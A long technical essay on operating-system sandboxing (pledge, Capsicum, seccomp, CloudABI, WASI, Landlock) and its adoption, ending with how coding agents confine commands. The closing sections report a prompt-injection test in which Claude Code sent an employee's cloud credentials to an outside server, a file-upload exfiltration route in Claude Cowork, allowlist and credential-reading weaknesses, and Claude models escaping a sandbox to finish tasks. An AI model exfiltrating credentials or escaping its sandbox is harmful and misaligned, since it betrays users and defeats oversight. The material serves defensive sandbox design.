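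If restrictions persist across `exec`, a child can never have more access than its parent. If the seccomp filter for `wc` also permitted `exec`, and `wc` started `sort`, the kernel would kill `sort` before its main code ran, because its start-up code has to open libraries, which the filter forbids. A parent therefore needs its own privileges plus those of every program it might start, directly or indirectly, and nobody can list all of those for a shell.

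OpenBSD's developers let a program's restrictions lapse when it runs another program, but they made permission to do so a separate promise, `exec`. `wc` does not need `exec`, so a hijacked `wc` cannot escape this way. If a program does promise `exec`, according to OpenBSD's manual the program it starts runs without pledge and "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". Most of OpenBSD's own tools do, but programs installed from elsewhere usually don't.

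Polo calls this pragmatic and thinks it is why pledge has spread to software not written for OpenBSD, but for the same reason hesitates to call pledge a sandbox. Polo also argues that nobody can put the shell `csh` under Capsicum, and in 2021 knew of no window manager, another kind of program that starts others, that ran under seccomp. Polo's claim that nobody can put `bash` under seccomp is too strong, because people run shells under Docker's default seccomp filter every day. However, that filter is so permissive that it does little to protect the files the shell can reach.

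### gmid's two processes

Polo's Gemini server, gmid, began as a single process that answered requests and forked to run CGI scripts, which are programs that generate pages on request. A script may need files or connections that the server never uses, so it could fail under the server's restrictions. Polo therefore split gmid into a listener, which handles network connections, and an executor, which starts scripts for the listener.

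On Linux and FreeBSD, only the listener is sandboxed. The executor has to stay outside the sandbox because any restrictions on it would also apply to the scripts it starts. On OpenBSD, Polo could restrict both. The listener runs with the promises `stdio recvfd rpath inet` and can access only the directories it serves. The executor runs with `stdio sendfd proc exec`, so it can start programs and pass descriptors to the listener, but it cannot open files or network connections itself.

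Alhindi and Hallett consider the OpenBSD version more secure for this reason. The advantage is limited because an attacker who took over the executor could use it to start a program that does open files. On all three systems, the scripts also start without the listener's restrictions. An attacker who hijacked the listener could presumably still make the executor run a script with input they chose, so security depends heavily on which requests the executor accepts.

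### A shell that cannot open sockets

OpenBSD restricts even its shell, `ksh`. The promises let `ksh` read, write and create files and start other programs, since users expect this from a shell, but they do not let it use the network. flak explains why with the example of a web server that runs small `ksh` scripts. If `ksh` had a bug like Shellshock, the 2014 flaw that let web requests run commands through `bash`, an attacker could take over the shell. Inside a `chroot` directory with only a few programs, the hijacked shell could run those programs but could not open sockets to explore the internal network.

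This example depends on the `chroot` directory, because on an ordinary system the hijacked shell could start `nc`, which makes its own promises and opens the connection. An AI agent that could not open a socket from the shell could do the same without exploiting any bug. Taking network access away from a shell is useful only if the programs it can start also lack network access.

A developer can use `unveil` to limit which programs a process may start, but not which arguments it passes to them. *pledge with a reëxecing process* (tedu, 2025) describes a web server that restarts by calling `exec` on its own program file, keeping its listening socket open so that no visitor loses a connection. The server needed the `pledge` promises for starting programs, and `unveil` allowed it to start only its own program. An attacker who took over the server could still restart it with different options,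 for example using `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, as its log file.

tedu considered the attack unlikely but fixed it anyway. The main process now starts a worker, which handles the visitors and gives up the right to call `exec`. Since the server already had a helper process, it now has three processes, and tedu thought the code was arguably better organised as a result.

### Exec promises

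OpenBSD also has a compromise between restrictions that persist and restrictions that lapse. The second argument of `pledge` originally held a list of paths. After OpenBSD 6.2, the developers changed it to a list of promises for any program the process starts:

```c
pledge("stdio proc exec",                       /* for this process */
    "stdio rpath wpath cpath tty prot_exec error");  /* for its children */
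```

A program that made this call could start a text editor that works on files but cannot use the network. The second list applies from the editor's first instruction, so it must also cover start-up. That is probably why it needs `prot_exec`, which lets a process load code, such as a shared library, into memory.

Some programs, such as `su`, gain root's powers when an ordinary user runs them. OpenBSD does not start such a program if the parent process has set exec promises. A sandboxed process on Linux can start the program, but it does not gain root's powers.

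A harder problem arises when the editor makes its own call to `pledge`. If the editor's usual list contains a promise that the parent did not grant, the kernel treats the call as an attempt to gain privileges and returns an error, and a carefully written program would then exit. If the parent's list includes the `error` promise, the kernel instead ignores the extra promises and reports success. If the editor later tries something forbidden, it gets an error and keeps running.

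This gives up the advantage of killing the program. OpenBSD's announcement of the change, quoted in *openbsd intro to update on pledge*, warns that "programs are full of unchecked system calls" and that continuing after a failure is risky. The developers accepted the risk here because a child program might not behave as the parent's code assumes.

In 2018, Beck described exec promises as "not easy to use today" and said they needed to be combined with `unveil`. Promises alone cannot limit which files a compiler reads or overwrites. Beck hoped for a `pledge` command that could start any program with a given list of paths and promises. The distant goal was `pledge make build`, which would confine a whole build and everything it runs.

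Exec promises seem to have changed little since then. Their wording in the OpenBSD 6.5 manual is almost identical to the wording in the May 2026 manual. In 2024 `ntpd`'s master process still passed `NULL` as the second argument and relied on each copy of `ntpd` it started to restrict itself. Alhindi and Hallett found no use of `error` in the OpenBSD packages they surveyed, which suggests that few developers outside the project impose promises on programs written by others.

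### Starting an unmodified program inside Capsicum

Exec promises apply even to programs that have not been adapted. Capsicum originally did not help with such programs, because a program had to call `cap_enter` itself after its libraries had loaded. In *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum*, Anderson, Godfrey and Watson (2017) tried to start ordinary programs already inside the sandbox, without adapting them.

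A program that starts in Capsicum's sandbox cannot look up any path, which causes problems before its own code runs. `exec` takes a path, though FreeBSD has a variant, `fexecve`, that takes a descriptor for the program file instead. Most program files also contain the path of the run-time linker, which loads the program's libraries. The kernel cannot look up that path either, and the linker normally looks up the libraries by path.

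Anderson and colleagues built a launcher, `capsh`, that works around these problems:

1. It opens the program, the run-time linker, the library directories and any other directories the program will need.
2. It lists the descriptors of the library directories in an environment variable, which survives `exec` just as the descriptors do.
3. It calls `cap_enter`.
4. It starts the linker as if it were the program, and tells it which descriptor holds the real one.

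FreeBSD's linker could not do the last step until developers changed it for this purpose.

Once the program is running, it will probably call `open` with a path, which the kernel would refuse. `capsh` therefore has the linker load an extra library, `libpreopen`, ahead of the C library. `libpreopen` contains its own versions of `open` and similar functions, which look up the path in a map of the directories that `capsh` opened. If descriptor 7 refers to `/usr/share`, then `open("/usr/share/dict/words")` becomes `openat(7, "dict/words")`, which the kernel allows. The program receives an ordinary descriptor, just as it would outside the sandbox.

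This worked for simple programs whose needs somebody could list in advance. `capsh` ran one program at a time and had no interactive mode, so it was hardly a shell. It could not have confined a whole `make build`, whose needs depend on what each step of the build runs.

Someone still has to decide which directories to open. Anderson and colleagues suggested using the command line, since a file name among the arguments may mean the program should have access to that file. This would work for `wc notes.txt`, but in `grep password notes.txt` the first argument is text to search for, and a launcher without specific rules for `grep` might also open a file named `password`. They also suggested that a package could list what its program always needs access to, such as a compiler's standard library.

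### Redirecting path lookups in the kernel

A later proposal to FreeBSD's developers tried to extend this method to larger programs. Its author had improved `libpreopen` and written a launcher that could run graphical applications, including ones that used the graphics processor. But the library had to replace every C library function that takes a path, which was tedious and produced fragile results. It also did not work for programs written in Go, which make system calls directly instead of going through the C library.

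All these system calls eventually reach one function in the kernel, `namei`, which looks up paths. The author first moved the map of directories there and then discovered a flaw in the whole idea. Suppose a launcher opens `/tmp/one` to stand for `/usr/local`, and `/tmp/two` to stand for `/usr/local/bin`. The program can then reach two different files by what should be the same path:

| How the program opens `/usr/local/bin/tool` | File it gets |
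|---|---|
| By its full path | `/tmp/two/tool` |
| By opening `/usr/local`, then `bin/tool` relative to that | `/tmp/one/bin/tool` |

In the second case, the program already holds a descriptor for `/tmp/one`, so the kernel never checks the map. The author called this "absolutely not acceptable" and abandoned maps.

The revised prototype instead uses a real directory tree, which the launcher's user assembles from mounted directories. The launcher opens the top of this tree and gives the kernel the resulting descriptor to use as the root for all path lookups. The author tried it with the text editor Helix. C and Go programs should behave alike under this scheme, since the substitution happens in the kernel.

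However, the kernel would have to allow many older system calls that Capsicum forbids. The author called this "rather scary" and said it would need serious testing. The prototype also covered only files. For network connections, the author suggested starting with replacement functions and Casper, and perhaps later adding a descriptor that permits connections to certain addresses.

FreeBSD already has jails, which give a group of processes its own directory tree, and the author conceded that the new method might not be worth the trouble just to confine old programs. Its main attraction was for new programs, because a developer could write an application for Capsicum and still use existing graphics libraries that weren't written for it.

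### CloudABI

Schouten took the opposite approach with CloudABI, removing ambient authority from the programming interface itself. CloudABI's documentation describes it as the standard Unix interface with capabilities added and everything incompatible with them removed. It has only 49 system calls, down from 57 in Schouten's 2015 talk. A process cannot open a file by its absolute path, connect to an address of its choice, or see which other processes are running. It is sandboxed from its first instruction, whereas a program that uses Capsicum starts with full access.

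To start another program under CloudABI, the parent supplies a descriptor for the program file and an explicit list of the descriptors that the new program will keep. On ordinary Unix, a new program can accidentally gain access through a descriptor that nobody remembered to mark for closing. Forgetting a descriptor under CloudABI instead leaves the program with too little access, which somebody is likely to notice.

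Users start a CloudABI program with a tool called `cloudabi-run`, which reads a description of what the program should have. For a small server like gmid, it might look like this:

```yaml
socket: !socket
  type: stream
  bind: 0.0.0.0:1965
site: !file
  path: /var/gemini
```

`cloudabi-run` creates the socket, opens the directory and passes both descriptors to the server, which gets nothing else. An ordinary server would read these settings from a configuration file and open the resources itself. The description given to `cloudabi-run` is both the configuration and the security policy, so the two cannot become inconsistent.

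The drawback is that every program needs porting, though the compiler's errors show developers where to make changes. The best example in Schouten's *What's Going On with CloudABI?* is LevelDB, a database library. The errors led developers to the one class that handles all its files, and they changed it to work within a directory descriptor.

By 2017, volunteers had also ported the Python interpreter and Bitcoin's server program, and an early version of the Django web framework could answer requests. Python had to find its modules through directory descriptors instead of paths. Even a one-line Python script had to change, because a CloudABI process has no standard output unless it is given one. In Schouten's example, the script gets the terminal from its start-up data and prints to it.

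CloudABI could not run an existing Unix program without porting it first. This matters most for shells and build tools, because they run other programs. Anyone porting `make` would also have to port the compiler, the linker and every script in the build, and change `make` to pass each one the right file descriptors.

### From CloudABI to WebAssembly

Nobody maintains CloudABI any more, but much of its design survives in WASI, the system interface for WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs that began in web browsers, and WASI lets these programs run outside the browser. The developers of Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, describe WASI as "greatly inspired by and directly derived from CloudABI". According to WASI's introduction, a program starts with no ambient authority and can do only what its host explicitly allows.

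WASI also borrowed from oblivious sandboxing. WASI libc, the C library for these programs, derives partly from CloudABI's but, unlike CloudABI's, provides `open`. It maps absolute paths to directories that the host has already opened, a technique its developers took from `libpreopen`. They built this mapping into the C library instead of loading it separately, and by the time Gohman wrote *Rewrite the preopen functionality*, the code had changed so much that the developers stopped tracking the original. Many C programs can therefore keep their calls to `open`, although a developer still has to recompile them.

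None of the 45 functions in WASI 0.1, the most widely supported version, starts another program, whereas CloudABI had its own versions of `fork` and `exec`. WASI 0.1 therefore needs no rules for what a child process inherits, but a shell compiled for it can't run commands unless the host provides another way to start them. A program can accept network connections on a socket the host gives it, but it can't open new connections.

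Because WASI libc uses a map of directories, it has the flaw that made the FreeBSD author give up on maps. Wasmtime's *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence*, a June 2026 report, reproduces it in C and Rust with both WASI 0.1 and 0.2. A user gives a program one directory as `/` and another as `/lib`, expecting the second to hide any `lib` directory inside the first. The program gets the second directory when it opens `/lib` by its full path, but it can still reach the `lib` inside the first by opening `/` and then `lib`.

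The program does not escape its sandbox this way, because the user had granted it everything under `/`. But a user who put a harmless directory at `/lib` to cover up private files would not have protected them. The report recommends that Wasmtime warn users about overlapping directories and perhaps later refuse them by default.

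## How far adoption went and why it stalled

CloudABI could run only programs ported to it, and few people ported any. Developers can add Capsicum, seccomp or pledge to an ordinary program, sometimes in a few lines, but most have not.

The best count comes from a survey by Alhindi and Hallett, carried out between April and August 2023. They downloaded the source code of the packages (installable units of software, often a single program or library) for four systems and searched the C, C++ and shell files for calls that switch on a sandbox. They discarded matches in comments, documentation and test code, and checked the rest by hand. They also installed a clean copy of each system and counted how many of the processes running after start-up were sandboxed.

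| System | Packages | Use a sandbox directly | Depend on a package that does | Sandboxed processes after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%) | 16.97% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora 37 | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%) | 37.28% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%) | 24.71% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%) | 45.18% | 3 of 47 |

Alhindi and Hallett report in their abstract that less than 1% of packages use sandboxing directly. This is true of every system except OpenBSD, where the share is about ten times FreeBSD's. Even that share is tiny compared with the share of OpenBSD's own processes that run in a sandbox.

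### What the package counts miss

Debian's share is too high because the survey counted 97 versions of Firefox as separate packages. Counting them as one would lower it to about 0.5%. Other errors make the shares too low. The totals include packages that contain only documentation, and the search did not cover source files in languages such as Go and Rust. On FreeBSD, the search may also have missed some sandboxes because it looked for `cap_enter` but not `caph_enter`, the helper function that many programs call instead. Even if the survey found only one in five sandboxed packages, the true share would be about 7% in OpenBSD and under 1% in FreeBSD.

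The survey also counted calls regardless of how much they restrict. For example, `arping` calls `unveil` on OpenBSD but makes the whole file system visible. Only 34 of the 43 FreeBSD packages call `cap_enter`. Unless the other nine enter the sandbox through the helper function, they only narrow the rights on some descriptors and keep their ambient authority.

The figures for indirect use are much larger, but they are weak evidence of protection. Alhindi and Hallett give the example of `deepin-terminal`, which is counted because it depends indirectly on the OpenSSH client. A sandbox in the client does not confine the terminal program.

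### OpenBSD's own programs

OpenBSD has a sandbox in 92% of the processes that run after start-up but in 1.5% of its packages. The figures differ because many of those processes come from the base system, whose programs the survey did not count as packages. Each BSD project develops its own base system, which includes the kernel, the C library and the standard tools.

The process counts are not fully comparable between systems. The Linux totals probably include dozens of kernel threads, which do the kernel's own work and don't need a sandbox. The counts also leave out tools that run only when someone starts them, such as FreeBSD's `tcpdump`. DevSecFlops concludes that Capsicum has "fairly good traction within FreeBSD", which is more adoption than the count of 3 of 47 suggests.

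*A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils* (Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari, 2026) followed OpenBSD's programs and libraries through 19 releases. Developers had already adapted many of them to use pledge and unveil before the two calls officially appeared in a release. Adoption then grew roughly linearly. The researchers concluded that adopting such restrictions is not necessarily as troublesome as the literature often suggests.

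This does not contradict the package survey, because the two studies cover mostly different programs. OpenBSD's developers also needed about nine years of steady work, spanning 19 releases at one every six months.

The studies also differ on which promises programs use. Alhindi and Hallett found that no OpenBSD package used the promises for setting the clock (`settime`), controlling tape drives (`tape`) or sending to groups of machines (`mcast`). Ruohonen and colleagues found that OpenBSD itself used nearly all the promises. `ntpd`, for example, needs `settime`. OpenBSD's developers probably chose the promises to suit the programs they maintained, which would have made those programs easier to convert than other people's.

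Base programs and packages on OpenBSD have equal access to `pledge` and `unveil`, so the gap in adoption between them must have a cause other than the mechanism.

### De Raadt's three tests

In 2015, in slides published by OpenBSD, the project's leader, Theo de Raadt, counted only 12 programs that used Capsicum, which was then more than five years old. He wrote that it required "intense modification of existing programs" and failed three of his tests: "ease of use", "applicability" and "use could be mandatory".

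The criticism that programs need intense modification is only partly fair. Anderson shows that about ten lines of code put bhyve, FreeBSD's program for running virtual machines, into Capsicum's sandbox. They load the error messages early, limit the output descriptors and call `cap_enter`. This was enough because bhyve, like Polo's gmid, could obtain what it needed before entering the sandbox or through descriptors it already held. `gzip` could not, so it needed a second process.

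Capsicum does worse on the other two tests. It did not suit programs, such as shells, that launch other programs with their own needs, so no project could have required it everywhere.

De Raadt's slides also criticised seccomp. He described the filter as stored apart from the program, so an update to either could leave them mismatched. Kees Cook (2015), in *evolution of seccomp*, replied for the Linux side that several of the criticisms were misunderstandings, and that a program normally defines the filter in its own source code, as it does with `pledge`. A mismatch can arise when a launcher imposes a filter on a program that was not written for one, but Cook considered this ability an advantage because it covers programs that nobody has converted. De Raadt's worry turned out to be partly justified, because Chromium's built-in filter broke when glibc changed.

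Cook also questioned the idea that `pledge` is mandatory. OpenBSD's kernel will run a program that never calls `pledge`, so the restriction is as optional as seccomp. Cook assumed de Raadt meant that `pledge` is no longer optional in practice once nearly every program has it built in.

Cook conceded that only a few Linux programs, such as Chrome and the file server vsftpd, had "bothered" with seccomp, and suggested that its fine detail might be why. The proposed remedy was to have the libseccomp library group system calls into categories, much as `pledge` does.

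### Effort and libraries

The usual explanation for slow adoption is that developers must find out what each program needs and, often, divide it into several processes. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviews 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems that split a program into parts with fewer privileges. Mainstream developers still do this mostly by hand, and it is "far from being a common engineering practice". Researchers have long recommended isolating secret keys, for instance, but the leading cryptography libraries have no workable way of doing it. Tools can automate the division, but the more they automate, the less they take into account what the program is for, and the resulting split may protect less.

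`pledge` has probably spread further than the other mechanisms because it takes less effort to adopt, but the amount of sandbox code doesn't predict adoption well. gmid's sandbox is about twenty times longer with seccomp than with Capsicum, yet the share of Linux packages that use seccomp is larger than the share of FreeBSD packages that use Capsicum. Ruohonen and colleagues also found little correlation between a program's size and the number of `pledge` and `unveil` calls in it. That is mildly encouraging for large programs, although counting calls doesn't measure the redesign behind them. `ntpd` needs only a few calls, but its developers spent years moving work between its processes.

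Reliance on external libraries seems to better explain why some programs were easier to convert than others. Schouten, a FreeBSD developer since 2008, thought Capsicum was "awesome" and worked as advertised, but that it "doesn't scale". Small shell tools were easy to convert, while programs that used external libraries were "exponentially harder". Developers had no guidance, so they worked by trial and error until the program ran correctly.

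Schouten used "exponentially" loosely, to describe experience rather than a measurement. The problem is real, though, because any of a program's libraries may open a file late, and the developer can't easily change most of them. OpenBSD's standard tools rely heavily on libraries that the project maintains itself, while a packaged desktop application may load dozens that OpenBSD doesn't maintain.

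But FreeBSD also maintains its own C library, and Schouten complained in 2015 that FreeBSD's libraries did not work well with Capsicum. Controlling a library helps only if someone adapts it. OpenBSD's developers adapted theirs while designing `pledge`, whereas FreeBSD's developers sandboxed `tcpdump` before Casper was ready.

### Several systems to support

A developer who needs a separate sandbox for each operating system may stop after one or two. On OpenBSD, `lowdown`, a Markdown conversion library, restricts itself near the start and again after set-up. On FreeBSD it does so only after set-up. The library's configuration files check for seccomp on Linux, but it never uses seccomp. `arping` has sandboxes for Linux and OpenBSD but none for FreeBSD.

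OpenBSD's base programs have to run only on OpenBSD, so their developers avoid the portability problem. That problem would also help explain FreeBSD's low share of sandboxed programs, since a Capsicum sandbox protects only the users of a fairly small system. It is a less convincing explanation for Linux, where the share is still below 1%. Many programs have most of their users on Linux, and a single seccomp sandbox would protect nearly all of those users.

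### Lost features and little reward

Users see no difference when a sandbox works perfectly, but they complain to the developer when it breaks a feature. Cook's word "bothered" fits this, and Alhindi and Hallett cite research in which developers put functionality ahead of security.

OpenBSD's developers were more willing than most to change a feature to make a restriction fit. They rewrote part of `patch` to avoid running `ed`, and they reconsidered the `revoke` system call, which closes a file in every process that has it open. `revoke` was meant for terminals, so that a new user's session could start safely, but had come to work on any kind of file. According to flak, the developers reviewed this while deciding what `pledge` should permit, and concluded that the wider use was unnecessary. A package maintainer can't remove a feature from the kernel, and would often need the original developer's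 agreement to remove one from the program.

The reward was also different on OpenBSD. Its developers added `pledge` even to `id`, which prints a user's name and number. flak admits that someone with exploitable bugs in `id` has more serious problems, but argues that converting everything proved that the method worked beyond the first five programs. It adds that after a hundred programs, the next hundred would probably not be so bad, and that the project gained "a nice number to brag about". Each small conversion therefore helped a shared effort even where it added little security, a benefit that an independent developer sandboxing one program doesn't get.

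That fits a survey by Witschey and colleagues, which Alhindi and Hallett cite. Developers in that survey were more likely to use a security tool if they saw other developers using it.

Alhindi and Hallett suggest removing the choice by making platforms secure by default. Their example is Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, which gives a program no access to the computer's resources unless somebody grants it. CloudABI was just as strict, but developers could decide not to write for it. A secure default is likely to spread only if developers want the platform for other reasons, and it doesn't protect programs already written for other platforms.

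### One project with control of everything

OpenBSD's developers control its kernel, C library and standard programs, which removes several of these obstacles. They can fix a library that opens files late, don't have to support other systems, and don't need an outside developer's permission to divide a program.

Shared control cannot fully explain the difference in adoption, because FreeBSD has it too. FreeBSD developers usually had to rearrange a program to suit Capsicum, while OpenBSD developers could often add a line describing what the program already did. OpenBSD's developers also set out to convert everything. On present evidence, wide adoption requires control of the code, an easy-to-use mechanism, and a decision to apply it everywhere.

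The advantage is smaller outside the base system, but it still exists. DevSecFlops attributes the spread of `pledge` among packages partly to its ease of use and partly to OpenBSD's developers maintaining the packages. They can add `pledge` to a program even if its original author has never used OpenBSD, but they then have to maintain the change. isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that critically reviews OpenBSD's security features, argues that dividing programs is feasible for software the project writes and maintains but won't scale to big external programs. OpenBSD has sandboxed at least one very large external program, Chrome, but Chrome's own developers had already divided it.

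### Capsicum on Linux

The people who wanted the Capsicum sandbox on Linux didn't control the kernel. Meredydd Luff made a first port in 2012. According to Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum for Linux*, David Drysdale of Google built on Luff's port for kernel version 3.11.1 and converted Capsicum's test suite.

In 2014 Drysdale sent the first part of the work to Linux's developers for review. Corbet (2014) called the patches "somewhat invasive" in *Capsicum for Linux*. They replaced about 100 calls to `fdget`, Linux's counterpart of FreeBSD's `fget`, with a version that also checks the descriptor's rights, and changed the surrounding code to handle a new kind of error. Watson and colleagues had made much the same change to FreeBSD, but they were working on their own system and did not have to persuade another project's maintainers.

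Another reason Corbet expected a "hard sell" was that developers could, in theory, use seccomp to impose all of Capsicum's restrictions, so someone was bound to ask why Linux needed both. The best argument for the port was that Linux users could benefit from the work FreeBSD's developers had already done on individual programs, but by 2014 they had adapted only a few.

Linux Journal's *diff -u* reports that the kernel developer Eric Biederman opposed the port, which would add an extensive new layer to the kernel when Linux already had its own "capabilities", which divide root's power into separate privileges. Drysdale replied that those were too coarse to extend into anything like Capsicum. Biederman also objected that Capsicum had no specification for revoking access after handing it to another process. Its designers had not agreed on one. Ben Laurie, one of them, had explained in 2011 that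 the kernel would have to track every capability derived from the original, and that somebody would have to decide who was allowed to revoke it.

De Raadt called the plans for Capsicum on Linux "a flop" in 2015. Google's repository was last changed in June 2020 and is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms' *capsicum-linux*.

Corbet notes that Drysdale had made one useful piece available independently of Capsicum. This option, `O_BENEATH_ONLY`, stops a process from using a directory descriptor to reach files outside that directory. Small additions like this are easier to review, but they leave the rest of the process's ambient authority in place.

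### The end of CloudABI

FreeBSD dropped CloudABI soon after its developers stopped maintaining it. *Drop cloudabi* (kib, 2021) proposed the removal in September 2021 and quoted the notice on CloudABI's C library, which described CloudABI as an "awesome experiment" that had not gained enough traction to be sustainable. A reviewer was sad to see it go but agreed that keeping it was a continuing burden with no value. The reviewer still wanted a way to start ordinary programs already inside Capsicum's sandbox, the way CloudABI programs had always started.

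CloudABI needed ported programs to attract users, but no one had a reason to port programs until it had users. Capsicum partly avoided this problem because FreeBSD's developers could convert their own tools one at a time while everything else ran as before.

Developers who adopt a mechanism also risk losing it later. DevSecFlops points out that Apple has deprecated the macOS calls that let a program sandbox itself, and that Java has discontinued its Security Manager, which restricted what Java code could do.

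### Landlock since 2023

Alhindi and Hallett found no package that used Landlock to build a sandbox. It appeared only in kernel packages, as test code and a sample program. But they did their survey when Landlock was still new, and Debian 11's standard kernel was too old to include it. Many programs that use Landlock are also written in Go or Rust, which the search did not cover.

The main Linux distributions, including Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, now enable Landlock, according to Landlock's *Integrations*. The page lists 55 projects, including Arch Linux's package manager, the network monitor Suricata and the compression tools of XZ Utils. The list is incomplete, and its maintainers have not audited the code. Six entries are only open proposals, including those for runc and for systemd, which starts most services on many Linux systems.

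Twenty-two of the 55 are libraries or launchers for sandboxing other software. `pledge`, by contrast, spread mainly through developers who added it to one program after another. The launchers are closer to what Cook had in mind in 2015 when he claimed, as an advantage of seccomp, that a launcher can confine a program nobody has converted.

Eight entries involve AI agents, of which three are agents or tools for building them and five are launchers designed to confine them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has adopted Landlock, while support in Google's Gemini CLI is still a proposal. *Sandlock* (2026), another launcher for code run by agents, combines Landlock with seccomp and names Capsicum as its "closest spiritual ancestor".

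A project on the list may not rely mainly on Landlock. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that on Linux, Codex now uses Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system and network. Codex keeps Landlock only as a "legacy fallback". Codex's developers had to write thousands of lines to support sandboxes on Linux, macOS and Windows, but they did not have to modify the commands that the agent runs.

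## Setting a fixed boundary around an agent's commands

Codex restricts commands from outside, so it can leave them unmodified. A command might be `grep`, a compiler or a script the model just wrote, and few such programs restrict themselves. The agent's developers therefore have to choose one boundary in advance, and it has to suit every command.

### What carries over from older programs

Tool processes start other programs, as shells do, and on Linux those programs inherit any seccomp or Landlock restrictions. Restricting the first process therefore also restricts the compiler that `make` starts, so nobody has to convert the compiler.

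Permitting only certain commands works about as badly for agents as it did for older programs. For example, an agent permitted to run the seemingly harmless `find` can use its `-exec` option to run any other program. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the code editor's developers built a sandbox instead of making their list of automatically approved commands far more detailed.

The division into a set-up phase and a work phase mostly doesn't carry over to agents. Unlike `tcpdump`, an agent may read a stranger's text in its first action, and it keeps needing new files and programs until the task is done.

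Attacking an agent is also easier than attacking Ghostscript with a hostile document, because the attacker only needs text that the model will follow (prompt injection) and doesn't have to exploit a bug. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks into three groups: users who ask for something harmful (on purpose or by accident), models that take a harmful action nobody asked for, and outside attackers. Anthropic also reports that some Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

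In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested employees by sending one of them a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Scanning web pages for hostile text would not have helped, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could have stopped the transfer.

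A boundary therefore has to be in place before the agent runs its first command, whatever the reason for running it. *Sandlock*, which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, assumes that anything inside the sandbox may be under an attacker's influence. It trusts only the kernel, the sandbox's supervising process and the program that communicates with the model.

Developers can sometimes recreate a set-up phase. The cloud version of Codex first installs the project's dependencies with network access, then removes any secrets and starts the agent offline, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This applies hoisting to a whole task. It works if developers can list the dependencies in advance, which is easier for an established project than for a new one.

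### Four coding agents

Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI can confine the commands they run on the user's own machine. The table summarises current documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Cursor's *Run Modes* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

| Agent | Mechanism | Default state | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux | On | The workspace and temporary directories, but not `.git` or Codex's settings | Off |
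| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux | Off | The working directory and a temporary directory, but not settings files or parts of `.git` | Each new host needs approval |
| Cursor | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock on Linux with Bubblewrap as a fallback | On in the recommended mode | The workspace and temporary directories, but not settings files or parts of `.git` | A built-in list of about 100 hosts, plus any the user adds |
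| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt on macOS, several kinds of container on Linux | Off | The project directory | Open under the default macOS profile |

The Gemini CLI entry now matters to fewer people because Google stopped serving individual accounts through the tool in June 2026 and directed those users to its Antigravity products, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. The settings shown in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* also have the sandbox off.

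On macOS, all four agents depend on Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox, whose interface Apple has deprecated. If Apple changed or removed that interface, the four developers would have to replace their macOS sandboxes at about the same time. This is probably not imminent, because Chrome and Apple's own applications also use Seatbelt, as Cursor points out.

Linux offers a wider choice of sandboxing mechanisms, but switching between them has drawbacks there too. When Codex moved from Landlock to Bubblewrap, OpenAI ended support for the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets people run Linux programs on Windows.

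### The proxy as a broker

Landlock cannot restrict which servers a process contacts, so agents that allow some network access need another way to check the destination. Claude Code uses a proxy, a program that makes connections for others. On Linux it works like this:

1. Bubblewrap starts the command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside.
2. Environment variables tell the command to send its web traffic to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
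3. The proxy compares the requested host name with the list of allowed hosts.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy connects and passes the data along.

The proxy is a broker, like Casper in FreeBSD. A command that ignores the proxy environment variables has no other route to the network, so it fails even if its server is on the allowlist. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` fail this way.

By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic. It relies on the host name the command gives it, and Anthropic warns that a hostile command could disguise its destination. Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` is risky even when the destination isn't disguised, because anyone can have an account there and upload data to it.

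Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could reach Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them. Someone reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic had treated its list of allowed hosts as a filter on destinations, and now describes each entry as a "capability grant" covering everything the host lets a visitor do. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The token is close to a capability in the older sense, since it is issued for the job and access now depends on it as well as on an address.

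Cursor's built-in list has the same weakness on a larger scale. Besides package registries, it includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and all of `googleapis.com`. The list saves users from approving each routine download, but several of its hosts also accept uploads from anyone with an account.

### Files that the agent can read

The agents' makers restrict writing much more tightly than reading. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. Google's default macOS profile also allows broad reading and leaves the network open. Cursor's default allows similarly broad reading, and its *sandbox.json reference* lists `~/.ssh`, where people keep private keys, as always readable under that setting. A command in Cursor's default sandbox can therefore read a private key and contact a host that accepts uploads.

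The rules are this generous because compilers and interpreters read files from all over the system, and a missing file can break a build in confusing ways. In October 2026 Cursor introduced a stricter mode, in which sandboxed commands can read only the workspace, paths the user has listed, and the system files that common tools need. From `~/.ssh` they can read only the list of known servers. OpenBSD programs limit their file access in a similar way with `unveil`, but Cursor chooses one set of system files for every program.

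Claude Code can also protect credentials by masking them. The command receives a placeholder instead of the real password or token, and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. A hijacked command can still use the credential at those hosts, but it cannot copy it for use elsewhere. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic and the user to name each credential to protect.

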